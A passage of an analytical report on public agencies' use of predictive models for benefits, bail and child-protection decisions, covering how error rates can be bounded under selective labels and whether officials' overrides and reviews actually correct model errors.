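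A stronger model with the full file could change the comparison in either direction. In Colorado, the workers could add to the score because they knew about the new allegation, which the score didn't take into account. A language model could read the allegation too. It might then make better decisions alone than the score would have, leaving the team with less to add, or it might point out details that a tired team had missed. An agency would have to repeat the three-way comparison with its own staff to find out.

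### Who is most at risk and who gains most

Like the Swedish tool, most of these models forecast how a person will do, not how much the agency's help would change that, so even a very accurate forecast can add little to officials' decisions.

Suppose Ingrid, the jobseeker from the Swedish example, has a 50 per cent chance of still being out of work in a year if she searches alone, and a 30 per cent chance with a coach. Another jobseeker, Nils, has an 80 per cent chance alone and 78 per cent with a coach. A model that ranks people by risk would correctly rate Nils as worse off and put him first for coaching. But if 100 people like Nils were coached, two fewer would be out of work a year later, compared with 20 fewer for 100 people like Ingrid. A more accurate risk forecast would still put Nils first, because it would not measure how much coaching helps.

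The Colorado teams may have been making this distinction. About 30 per cent of the children with the highest score had had an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might have done little for them. Grimon and Mills think the workers were partly judging how much difference a visit would make, which would explain how children became safer without more visits to those with high scores. They did not test that explanation directly.

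An agency could try to predict a programme's benefit directly, but that is harder. No one can observe how participants would have fared without the programme, so a model has to learn from comparisons between similar people who did and did not take part. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, warns that such estimates generally need strong assumptions.

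An agency can also have good reasons to serve the people at greatest risk even when others would gain more. The Swedish agency has a duty to give them priority, and many people would think it unfair to leave Nils without help because he is hard to help. Predicting risk is then sensible, but the agency still needs to check what its help achieves for the people it selects.

### A better score or more places

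An agency can spend money on its model or on more coaches, places or inspectors. Perdomo compares these choices with his prediction-access ratio, which is the benefit of slightly expanding a service divided by the benefit of slightly improving the predictions used to decide who gets it.

In his simplest case, where the benefits of a service follow a linear regression model, the ratio is

γ / α

Here α is the share of people the agency can serve, and γ is the square root of the share of variation in benefits that the model explains. Suppose the model explains 4 per cent of the variation, so that γ is 0.2, and the agency has places for 5 per cent of people. The ratio γ/α is then 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. A small expansion does four times as much good as an equally small improvement in prediction, so the agency should expand unless that costs more than four times as much as the improvement. The formula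 applies only to services that help most of the people who would get them, which excludes decisions such as bail, where extending the measure to more people can harm them.

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used records of about 274,000 German jobseekers to identify people who would be out of work for more than a year, about 15 per cent of cases. Their model explained only 15 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for such forecasts. The 10 per cent of people with the longest predicted unemployment included 28 per cent of the long-term unemployed, and the top 25 per cent included 56 per cent.

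For 100,000 jobseekers, of whom 15,000 are heading for long unemployment, those rates give:

| People the agency interviews | Long-term unemployed found | Interviews per person found |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 1,500 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 chosen by the model | 4,200 | 2.4 |
| 25,000 chosen by the model | 8,400 | 3.0 |

The model is well worth having because it helps the agency find almost three times as many people as a random draw would with the same staff. But with 10,000 interviews, the agency still misses 10,800 of the people it is looking for, and a slightly better score would not halve that number or the staff's workload. With 15,000 more interviews, the agency would find another 4,200 people.

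Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also compared their model with a simple decision tree that asks at most four questions about each person and fits on a sheet of paper. The tree found 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people at risk, depending on how many people the agency could screen. An agency could make up the difference by interviewing some more people, and keep a tool that its caseworkers can explain. Better prediction helps most when an agency can predict almost nothing or already predicts almost perfectly, and most agencies are in between.

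These calculations assume that choosing the wrong person wastes only an interview. That is reasonable for a half-hour conversation, but not for a six-month course that delays a return to work. They also count the people an agency finds, whether or not it helps them. The 4,200 extra jobseekers benefit only if a coach or course is available after the interview, and if it works.

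## Why a model's error rate stays uncertain

Comparing a model with officials requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and agencies often don't know. New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance before their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of how one of its tools works, describes a model that scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to an official, who decides whether to pay.

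DWP paid out about £800 million in advances in 2024–25. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from the department's top civil servant, estimates that between £0 and £60 million of this was fraudulent, or up to 7.5 per cent. The range is wide because DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances, so it infers the figure from its wider fraud statistics. Its range for 2021–22 was £20 million to £85 million. The two ranges overlap, so they don't show whether fraud rose or fell. If DWP doesn't know how much fraud there is, it can't work out what share the model misses.

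### Selective labels

Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that an agency sees only for cases it treated one way. A court finds out whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if a judge releases him. If a model recommends detention and the judge agrees, nobody learns whether the recommendation was a false positive. In the restaurant office, the hidden errors are false negatives. Inspectors soon discover whether a high-scoring kitchen is clean, but they don't visit a filthy kitchen with a low score.

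Testing a bail model only on released defendants can give a misleading error rate, because judges don't choose whom to release at random. Suppose two defendants have identical records, and the judge releases only the one whose sister has come to court and promised to drive him to his hearing. If he turns up, his case will make that record look safer in the data, and the model will underestimate the risk for the defendant without such help. The distortion can also run the other way. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate a model's accuracy if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

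### Labels that record past decisions

Sometimes every case has a label, but the label records an official's decision, which may be wrong. The advances model learned from the outcomes of past requests. DWP's fairness assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if the official then refused to pay. If an official refuses an honest claimant because her tenancy agreement looks odd, the referral therefore counts as correct. If officials often make that mistake, the model learns to refer people like her, and its test results improve.

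DWP sensibly mixes the model's referrals with randomly chosen low-risk requests and doesn't tell officials which requests the model picked. This prevents a high score from swaying their decisions, but their own habits can still affect them. The model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals as UK nationals, and officials then refused referred requests from the two groups at about the same rate. If officials are too suspicious of foreign documents, the model's real error rate for non-UK nationals is higher than the refusal rate suggests.

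Past decisions can also mislead a model even when the labels are accurate. *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, gives the example of an employment service that has prioritized some jobseekers for support. Suppose the service spent years coaching office workers over 55, and this helped many of them find jobs. A model trained on data from those years will rate similar workers as being at low risk of staying unemployed. If the service then stops coaching people with low-risk ratings, the forecasts for them will be wrong.

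### Changes in the population or the law

An error rate applies to the people and rules in place when it was measured. Even if a model stays equally accurate for each kind of person, its overall error rate will change when the mix of people does. UK benefit payments show how large this effect can be. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) found that overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7 per cent of spending to 8.5 per cent in a year, while the rate across all benefits fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Universal Credit has one of the highest overpayment rates, and its share of spending grew from 22.3 to 25.7 per cent, partly because the Department for Work and Pensions was moving people onto it from older benefits.

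Rates also change within a single benefit. Overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, rose from 1.3 to 2.3 per cent in the same year, mainly because more people failed to report that their condition had improved. An agency that had tested a fraud model on the earlier year's claims would have had outdated information about the overpayments it was trying to detect.

A change in the law can do more damage because old records then show who qualified under rules that no longer apply. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues add that a new policy can alter how staff record outcomes, and that people who commit fraud adapt to the system used to detect them. DWP retrains its model after a significant drop in performance, but can do so only once it has detected the drop.

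### Small groups

Few people over 66 can claim Universal Credit, including some whom DWP moved from tax credits. Claimants over 66 made up 0.1 per cent of the data in the fairness assessment. The model was 49 times as likely to refer them as it was to refer people aged 35 to 44, but officials refused their referred requests less than a quarter as often. DWP advises caution about these figures because the group is so small.

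A measured error rate is less certain when the group is small. If 5 of a group's 20 referrals are wrong, the measured error rate is 25 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 9 to 49 per cent. If 500 of 2,000 are wrong, the measured rate is the same, but the plausible range is 23 to 27 per cent.

Still, the result for the over-66s is hard to dismiss as a fluke. The model was also 2.8 times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65 as people aged 35 to 44, and officials refused the older group's referrals only 58% as often. DWP concluded that the model was working less well than expected for some ages and decided to retrain it.

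DWP has no figures for many groups because it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70 per cent of claimants have answered its optional equality question about it, and too few of the referred claimants had. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could check, because it could work that out from dates of birth. The analysis therefore does not show whether the model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another.

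### Errors that nobody reports

Complaints and appeals are an easy way to learn about errors, but many people don't know they have anything to complain about. The National Audit Office reports that around a tenth of people on Personal Independence Payment and a fifth of those on Disability Living Allowance, an older benefit, get less than they are eligible for because they haven't told the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that their condition has worsened or that they need more help. DWP estimated these shares by checking a sample of claims. A count of complaints would have missed most of these people, since anyone who knew enough to complain could have reported the change instead.

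A model's errors can stay hidden for the same reason, as Ingrid's case showed. And an applicant whom a model wrongly approves has good reason not to report the error.

### Putting bounds on the error rate

An agency that doesn't know the outcome of every case can still calculate the lowest and highest error rates consistent with its records. Suppose a model decides 10,000 applications for a home-repair grant. It approves 8,000, and later checks show that 400 of those applicants did not qualify. It refuses the other 2,000. Of these, 500 appeal, and the appeals show that 200 should have received the grant. Nobody knows how many of the 1,500 who did not appeal should have received it.

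If the model was right about all 1,500, its error rate is

(400 + 200) / 10,000 = 6%

If it was wrong about all of them, the rate is

(400 + 200 + 1,500) / 10,000 = 21%

An agency that counts only the errors it has found will report an error rate of 6 per cent, the lowest its records allow. If it instead assumes that the 1,500 people who did not appeal were in the right as often as those who did, which was 40 per cent of the time, it would add 600 errors and report 12 per cent. The true rate may be lower than that, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but it may be higher if the people with the strongest cases are too ill or too busy to do so.

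The agency can do better by checking a random sample of the 1,500. Suppose a proper check costs £200, and each sample finds that 30 per cent of the refusals were wrong. The table gives the range for the model's overall error rate, using a method whose ranges contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

| Unknown refusals checked | Cost | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 6% to 21% |
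| 50 | £10,000 | 8.6% to 12.4% |
| 150 | £30,000 | 9.5% to 11.5% |
| 600 | £120,000 | 10.1% to 10.9% |
| All 1,500 | £300,000 | 10.5% |

The first 150 checks narrow the range for the error rate from 15 percentage points to about 2. The next 450 cost three times as much and narrow it by little more than one further point. A small audit is therefore usually good value, but a large one is worth the money only if a small difference in the error rate could change the decision.

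The sample has to be random, and the checkers have to check everyone in it. If they can't trace 30 of the 150 people, a fifth of the sample is still unknown. That fifth represents about 300 of the 1,500 refusals, which adds 3 percentage points back to the range.

DWP already sends a random sample of low-risk advance requests to officials, partly to look for fraud that the model has missed. It reports only that officials judge the model's referrals to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample that includes both high- and low-risk cases. Officials might be refusing 29 per cent of referrals and 10 per cent of the sample, or 2.9 per cent and 1 per cent. In the second case, 97 of every 100 referrals would be false alarms. DWP could show how often referrals are false alarms by publishing the two percentages.

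Checks also have consequences for the people involved. When the model referred a request and an official approved it, the claimant received the payment a median of one day later than claimants whose requests no fraud control had flagged. The consequences are far more serious in bail cases. No one can tell from rereading a file whether a detained person would have returned to court, so a random audit would mean releasing a random sample of people whom the judge would otherwise have jailed.

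### Narrowing the range without new checks

Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from an agency's existing records. One method uses the fact that courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, for example by rota, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 9 of them miss court. No one knows how many of the 40 she jailed would have missed it, so if everyone went free, the total could be anywhere from 9 to 49. A lenient colleague who sees similar defendants releases 90 of every 100, and 24 miss court. Only 10 outcomes are unknown, so the total is between 24 and 34. Because the defendants are similar, this range also applies to the strict judge. Subtracting the 9 she released who missed court leaves 15 to 25 of the 40 she jailed who would have missed it. The rest, also between 15 and 25, would have appeared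 and were jailed needlessly. Her own records alone would have allowed any number from 0 to 40.

An analyst can bound the model's false positives by repeating the calculation for only the defendants the model would flag. The method fails if the rota doesn't assign defendants to judges arbitrarily, or if judges affect attendance in some way besides deciding whom to release. For example, if the lenient judge also has her clerk text defendants a reminder the night before, their attendance no longer shows how the strict judge's defendants would have behaved if released.

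Partial identification means reporting the range of values that the data and some stated assumptions allow. In the method from *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022), an analyst sets a limit on how far unseen cases differ from seen ones with similar records, then calculates the resulting range. In the grant example, 40 per cent of the refusals with known outcomes were wrong. If the agency assumes that the rate for the other 1,500 refusals is within 15 percentage points of that, between 375 and 825 of them were wrong, and the overall error rate is between 9.8 and 14.3 per cent.

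The 15 points are a judgement, and a critic may prefer 30. So it helps to ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the agency will keep the model if its error rate is below 15 per cent. The agency can then keep the model unless at least 900 of the 1,500 refusals were wrong. That would be an error rate of 60 per cent, 20 points higher than among the people who appealed. Rambachan and colleagues did a similar exercise with loan applications to an Australian bank. A credit score looked more accurate for richer applicants than for poorer ones, and they calculated how different the unseen cases would have to be for that gap to disappear.

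An agency often needs to know only whether another rule would be better than its present one, and Liu and colleagues offer a test for this. The test assumes that the present rule was right in every case where the outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favourable to that rule. If the other rule still makes fewer errors, it makes fewer whatever the missing outcomes really are.

Suppose a rival model for the home-repair grant would correct 250 of the 600 known errors and make 50 new ones. It would also approve 100 of the 1,500 people whose outcomes are unknown. If all 100 approvals were mistakes, the rival would still make 100 fewer errors than the present model (250 − 50 − 100). If all 100 people deserved the grant, it would make 300 fewer. The rival's error rate could be anywhere from 4 to 19 per cent, which overlaps almost entirely with the present model's 6 to 21. Yet the rival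 is certainly better, by 1 to 3 percentage points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 1,400 people whom both models would refuse.

Liu and colleagues also require a rival rule to improve accuracy for each of two groups, such as men and women, without widening the gap in how often the groups get a given decision. When the current rule fails their test, they show how to construct a single rival that meets all these conditions for every possible set of missing outcomes. The result covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and they have not yet applied it to an agency's records.

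They also show that an exact figure is possible if, among people with the same recorded facts, chance alone decided who was approved and everyone had some chance of approval. The approved people can then stand in for the refused. An agency could meet these conditions with a lottery, but it can't assume they hold where officials relied on interviews or unrecorded history, like the sister in the courtroom.

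### A confident model can still be unreliable

Some models attach a confidence figure to each output. An official can take 90 per cent to mean that the model is wrong one time in ten only if somebody has checked such figures against actual results. Among 1,000 cases to which the model gave 90 per cent, it should be right in about 900. If it is right in only 700, the figure overstates the model's reliability, and an official could not discover this from a single file.

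If a model gives its answers a 60 per cent chance of being correct and is right in 60 of every 100 such cases, each answer is very uncertain, but the agency knows to expect about 40 errors in every 100.

Errors in the labels also affect a model's confidence figures. The advances model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, but it learned from the outcomes of past requests, and DWP judges whether it is right by whether an official refuses the request. A figure of 0.9 may therefore be closer to the chance that an official would refuse than to the chance of fraud. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates can help officials decide when to step in. The estimates can do this only after the agency has compared them with true outcomes. The same condition applies to a model that withholds its output when its confidence is low.

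### Whether officials' errors are better known

For many decisions, the officials' error rate is also unknown. In the Wisconsin bail trial, anywhere from none to nearly all of the judge's demands for cash could have been unnecessary. DWP tests its officials' accuracy no better than the model's, because it treats their refusals as correct.

The objection is weaker where an agency audits its existing decisions. DWP checks samples from its main benefits, and those sampled for 2025–26 made up 91 per cent of spending. It estimates that official error led to £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments, out of £311 billion. In the United States, almost 11 per cent of payments from the food-aid programme SNAP contain errors, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026).

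Even these figures have gaps. The SNAP rate is the share of benefits paid above or below what people should have received (Lieb, 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs*). It excludes families whom officials wrongly turned away, because they received no payment. DWP assumes a rate for benefits it has never sampled, typically borrowing it from a similar benefit. The National Audit Office also disputes what counts as an official's error. DWP blames claimants for some misreported benefit income that was already in its own records, and failures to take account of such income cost £62 million in the benefits it sampled.

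Uncertainty about the error rates of both the model and the current process doesn't justify choosing either one, but it is a reason to compare them on the same cases, because the difference between the rates can be much clearer than either rate. In the Wisconsin trial, for example, Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate how much the score changed the number of unnecessary cash bail decisions, but not the number itself.

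If an agency has audited its officials but not its model, relying on the model instead of the officials would replace a known error rate with an unknown one. The agency can estimate the model's error rate by auditing a random sample of the model's decisions, including refusals, in the same way.

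## Whether officials correct the model's errors before deciding

An agency that can't measure its model's error rate may still feel safe using the model if an official reviews each output before it takes effect. The case for relying on that review has four premises: officials know relevant things that the model doesn't, they can use that knowledge to tell when an output is wrong, they then override it, and their overrides fix more errors than they add.

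Officials' extra knowledge reduces errors only if their overrides fix more errors than they add, which is hard to do. Defenders of review often show only that officials know more than the model. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. An official overrides half of the wrong ones, which fixes 50 errors, and 5 per cent of the 900 correct ones, which adds 45. The total falls from 100 errors to 95. Had she overridden 6 per cent of the correct ones, she would have added 54 errors and raised the total to 104.

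Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the official overrides, and k the share of correct outputs that she overrides. If all errors are equally bad, review helps only when

h / k > (1 − e) / e

For review to improve accuracy when the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, an official has to be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. If the model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, she has to be more than 49 times as likely. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as models improve, unless the errors it catches are much worse than the ones it adds. An agency that doesn't know the model's error rate can't tell how well its officials need to distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones.

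### Bail judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether judges' overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations helped in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. It uses about 38,000 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judge receives a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contains facts that the scores ignore, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and any aggravating factors noted by a court officer.

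The model recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants, but judges released 54 per cent of them. Judges also detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing.

Judges make some of those overrides only because they are more lenient or stricter than the model's designers. To remove the effect of this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the model at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or face a new arrest. If only 13 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's choices added three cases of misconduct. A judge who ranks defendants as the model does but uses a different cutoff performs the same as the model on this measure.

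To get around selective labels, the researchers relied on the court's shift system, which assigns judges more or less at random. Among defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share the judge released, then extended the line to estimate the rate for a judge who releases everyone. Many judges already released nearly all of these defendants, so the line didn't have to extend far. Without this step, anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the judges could have been worse than the model, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved.

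The judges' overrides raised misconduct among people released by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the model would have done at their release rate, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the model about equally often and for defendants with similar scores, but they used information outside the score differently. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors. After hearing a case in which another defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct among those they released. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better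 judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

All of these judges knew things that the model didn't, but most of them made worse decisions when they acted on their own view. Letting only the skilled tenth override the model would require identifying them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many skilled judges there were, but with an average of about 600 cases per judge, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones were skilled.

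### Swedish caseworkers with other aims

Rambjer applied the same method to the Swedish employment service, using 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The agency's booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers practically at random. In about 13 per cent of cases, the caseworker departed from the tool's choice between independent job search and some kind of programme.

Her main measure is the share of people who found work among those a caseworker left to search alone. A caseworker who is good at spotting who can manage alone will have a high share. Overall, the share was roughly 58 per cent, 1.3 percentage points lower than if the tool had chosen the same number of people. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers beat the tool.

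This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than the bail result, because the caseworkers may have had a different goal from the one Rambjer measures. In the earlier example, a caseworker who gives the only coaching place to Ingrid does badly on Rambjer's measure because she leaves Nils to search alone. But with the chances given there, her choice gives an expected 0.90 jobs between the two, compared with 0.72 if Nils gets the place.

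Rambjer found some evidence that caseworkers pursue other aims. They had to record a reason whenever they rejected a recommendation of coaching. When the reason was that the jobseeker had good prospects, more of those jobseekers found work than if the caseworkers had chosen at random. She argues that the result should have been worse than random if poor forecasting explained the whole shortfall. The caseworkers who departed most from ranking people by need also had higher employment among the people they sent to programmes. They may have picked people who would benefit, as with Ingrid, or people who were likely to find work anyway.

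However, other aims don't justify the overrides. If caseworkers had generally been giving places to people like Ingrid, total employment should have risen with the number of overrides, but it fell. Even a reasonable correction can go wrong. The tool recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects warranted, and caseworkers offset this by giving more places to natives. Employment among natives then fell, while employment among immigrants stayed the same.

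Her results were also affected by a rule in 2022 that caseworkers needed a committee's approval to override the model. A caseworker who could see that Ingrid needed a coach might not have asked for approval, so the study provides little evidence about overrides that caseworkers can make on their own.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

The best evidence that staff can resist a faulty model comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the tool adds a mandatory flag, and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

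The county later discovered a fault. Some database queries had been returning zeros in place of real figures, so workers saw scores that the model would not have produced from the correct data. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 10,946 reports up to December 2017. The two matched exactly in only 22 per cent of cases. In 53 per cent, the displayed score was too low, though usually not by much. (Some of the mismatch arose because the records themselves changed after the call.)

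Workers used the tool but didn't simply follow what it displayed. After it was introduced, they investigated 77 per cent of the reports that should have carried a mandatory flag, up from 65 per cent, and fewer of the rest. But 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried a flag appeared without one, and workers investigated these about as often as those that had one. Among reports with the same recalculated score, workers were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. Those investigations also led to family services or a reopened case more often, which suggests they were worthwhile.

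The fault did not affect families at random, which limits what the study can prove. Families whose scores came out too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same recalculated score, and workers may have responded to that danger without suspecting that the score was wrong. Agency staff also decide which families receive services, so receiving services is an imperfect sign that an investigation was needed. Still, workers who relied only on the displayed score would have investigated fewer of these cases.

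Fogliato and colleagues suggest why they didn't. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the correct records in the county's data system even when the tool was reading zeros. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed.

Workers did less well when the fault flagged a report by mistake. They seemed to investigate these reports more often than comparable ones, and the investigations led to services less often. There were only 41 such reports, too few to be sure, but one would expect this pattern if having to ask a supervisor discourages workers from overriding a flag.

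### Why the findings differ

| Study | What counted as a better decision | What staff had besides the model's output | Which overrides it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Less misconduct at the same release rate | A written report, usually read before a hearing of under five minutes | Any, since judges were free to override |
| Rambjer, job programmes | More people finding work among those left to search alone | A remote meeting with standard questions | Mainly those that needed no committee approval |
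| Fogliato and colleagues, child protection | More investigations that led to services | The call and the correct records | Decisions made while many displayed scores were wrong |
| Wisconsin bail trial | Fewer needless demands for cash and fewer releases followed by an arrest | The case as presented at the first hearing | All of one judge's decisions, with and without the score |

The hotline result is compatible with the two less favourable studies. An official needs much less skill to improve on a system that is producing many bad outputs, as the formula for h / k implies, and the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers were reviewing tools that worked as designed. The hotline workers also had a source of facts that the fault hadn't affected, whereas a judge who overrides the model from the written report is mostly reweighing information the model already used.

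The two bail studies seem to conflict more directly, since the Wisconsin judge made fewer needless demands for cash than the model's recommendations alone would have. But those recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions, so some of the judge's advantage may have come from being more lenient, a difference that Angelova and colleagues remove from their comparison. The Wisconsin judge may also have been one of the skilled minority.

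An agency therefore can't assume that a finding about review in one office applies to another without checking what information its own staff can see. For example, if the hotline workers had lost access to the underlying records, they would have had only the information from the call to check a wrong score against.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that review is valuable. Some of the 41 policy documents in Green's survey do more than restrict "solely" automated decisions. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that use facial recognition. Green found that such policies rarely cite evidence that people can do the review required of them. Those that discuss the research usually include a warning that people rely too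 much on algorithms.

He concludes that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies demand, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty tools. A tool that looks too error-prone to decide alone becomes acceptable once an official has to approve its output, even if the official catches no errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

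The strongest reply is that review can be worth having as protection against system faults, even if it somewhat reduces accuracy when the system is working normally. The Allegheny tool, whose official documents Green surveyed, displayed wrong scores for many months, and the workers' judgement limited the damage. Suppose overrides add one error per 100 decisions in a normal month but prevent 20 per 100 in a month when the system is faulty. Review then reduces errors overall if the system is faulty in more than about one month in 21.

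That reply holds only if staff can still recognise bad outputs when a fault occurs, and if nothing cheaper would catch the fault. An automatic alarm for a sudden run of zeros might have caught the Allegheny fault in a week. The reply is also compatible with much of Green's position. He wants agencies to produce evidence that human review works before they use it to justify a tool, not to drop review and let models decide alone. The bail and Swedish results show why an agency shouldn't assume that review works.

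His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise a human reviewer. Agencies do use that promise to defend their tools. At a congressional hearing in July 2026 on AI in veterans' disability claims, an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said that every claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation", according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how many of the tools' errors those employees catch.

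### How a model's influence can weaken review

Staff who review a model well at first may stop doing so as the model gains influence, partly because they have less reason to look closely. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes and catches every error. An official will find an error about every 3.3 hours of checking if one output in 10 is wrong, but only about every 33 hours if one in 100 is wrong. An official with a daily target will be tempted to skip the check, and on most days nothing bad will happen. Earlier research that Fogliato and colleagues review found that time pressure increases over-reliance on automated advice, while holding people accountable for their decisions reduces it.

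It is hard for an agency to tell whether officials have stopped correcting the model's errors, because the override rate falls both when the model improves and when staff stop reading the files.

Officials can approve decisions without reading them even when no model is involved. In 2024 the VA's inspector general received an allegation that a senior employee in Philadelphia was "blindly" approving hundreds of disability decisions a day. The resulting report, *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), blamed poor supervision. The second signature on each decision had evidently become a formality, and an agency that relies on signatures as a check on a model runs the same risk.

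Skill may fade more slowly. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether workers who joined the hotline after the tool arrived would have done as well as those who had learned to read the raw records. If a fifth of an office's staff leave each year and their replacements learn the job with the model switched on, then after five years only about a third of the staff will have ever worked without it. None of these studies measured how well such an office copes with a fault, so the loss of skill is plausible but not yet shown. This risk matters most for the insurance argument, because a fault might not appear until most of the people who could have recognised it have left.

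### Fewer people to do the checking

Agencies often adopt models to save staff time. If they then cut staff, or adopted the models to make up for earlier cuts, they have fewer people to check the outputs. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at an event in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Another speaker, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop.

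Rojas was talking about IT work, so his remark isn't evidence about benefit decisions. But his reason for giving up human review was a shortage of people, and he didn't argue that the agents had become reliable enough not to need it.

For veterans' benefits claims, the VA uses a tool called Automated Decision Support, which searches a veteran's file and federal records for evidence and summarizes it for the employee who sets the disability rating. At the July hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the department had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that its automated tools often produced incorrect information, which left examiners feeling like unpaid software testers.

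A summary is particularly hard to review because an employee can check whether the evidence it lists is real, but has to search the whole file to find what it left out, which is the work the tool is meant to save. In 2023 the VA's inspector general found that the tool had missed relevant information. *Automating The Backlog* (2025) reports that about 27 per cent of the records reviewed contained errors. The VA has since changed the system, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. Jason Anderson, a claims rater who left the VA in May 2025, told The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, that the tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed. In 2025 the VA also raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month.

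The evidence on whether decisions got worse is mixed. In May 2026, The War Horse reported that the VA was deciding 94 per cent of individual medical issues correctly, against a target of 98 per cent. That was below the roughly 97 per cent of early 2022 but the best figure in two years, and the department reached it while it was using more automation and had stopped hiring. Some observers blame the earlier fall on the thousands of new employees who needed training. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) gives a bleaker account from November, in which employees describe mistakes by an automated tool that can delay or deny benefits. To separate the tool's effect from those of staffing, training and overtime, the VA would have to compare similar claims that employees decided with and without the tool.

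Its routine quality checks can't show which raters are good at correcting the tool. A specialist reviews three to five random claims from each rater every month, or at most 60 a year. If 10 of those 60 contain an error, the rater's true error rate could plausibly be from 9 to 28 per cent.

The VA has gone further with some benefits for veterans' survivors, which its system can grant without a reviewer. The system reads scanned documents, applies fixed rules, grants the claim and writes the letter. It sends claims it can't grant to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that the system granted about 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of these grants, but at least 2 per cent led to improper payments. At least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural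 fault, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence.

Every letter produced by a badly written rule shares the same error until somebody notices, whereas an employee who forgets to list a piece of evidence spoils only one letter. The VA was less likely to notice because its quality checklist for automated decisions was less rigorous than the one for decisions by staff. The checklist mainly covered whether the system had extracted the data and followed its rules correctly, and included little about whether the resulting decision and letter met the legal requirements.

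## Whether errors can be corrected after the decision

If the official who reviews an output misses a mistake, someone may still correct it after the decision takes effect. An agency that relies on this needs to know how many mistakes people actually correct.

Correcting a wrong decision takes five steps. The person affected has to learn of the decision, understand its basis, be able to challenge it, get it reversed before it does lasting harm, and receive compensation for any harm in the meantime. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1,000 people a heating grant. The rates below are invented, and each is the share of people who complete a step after completing the one before it.

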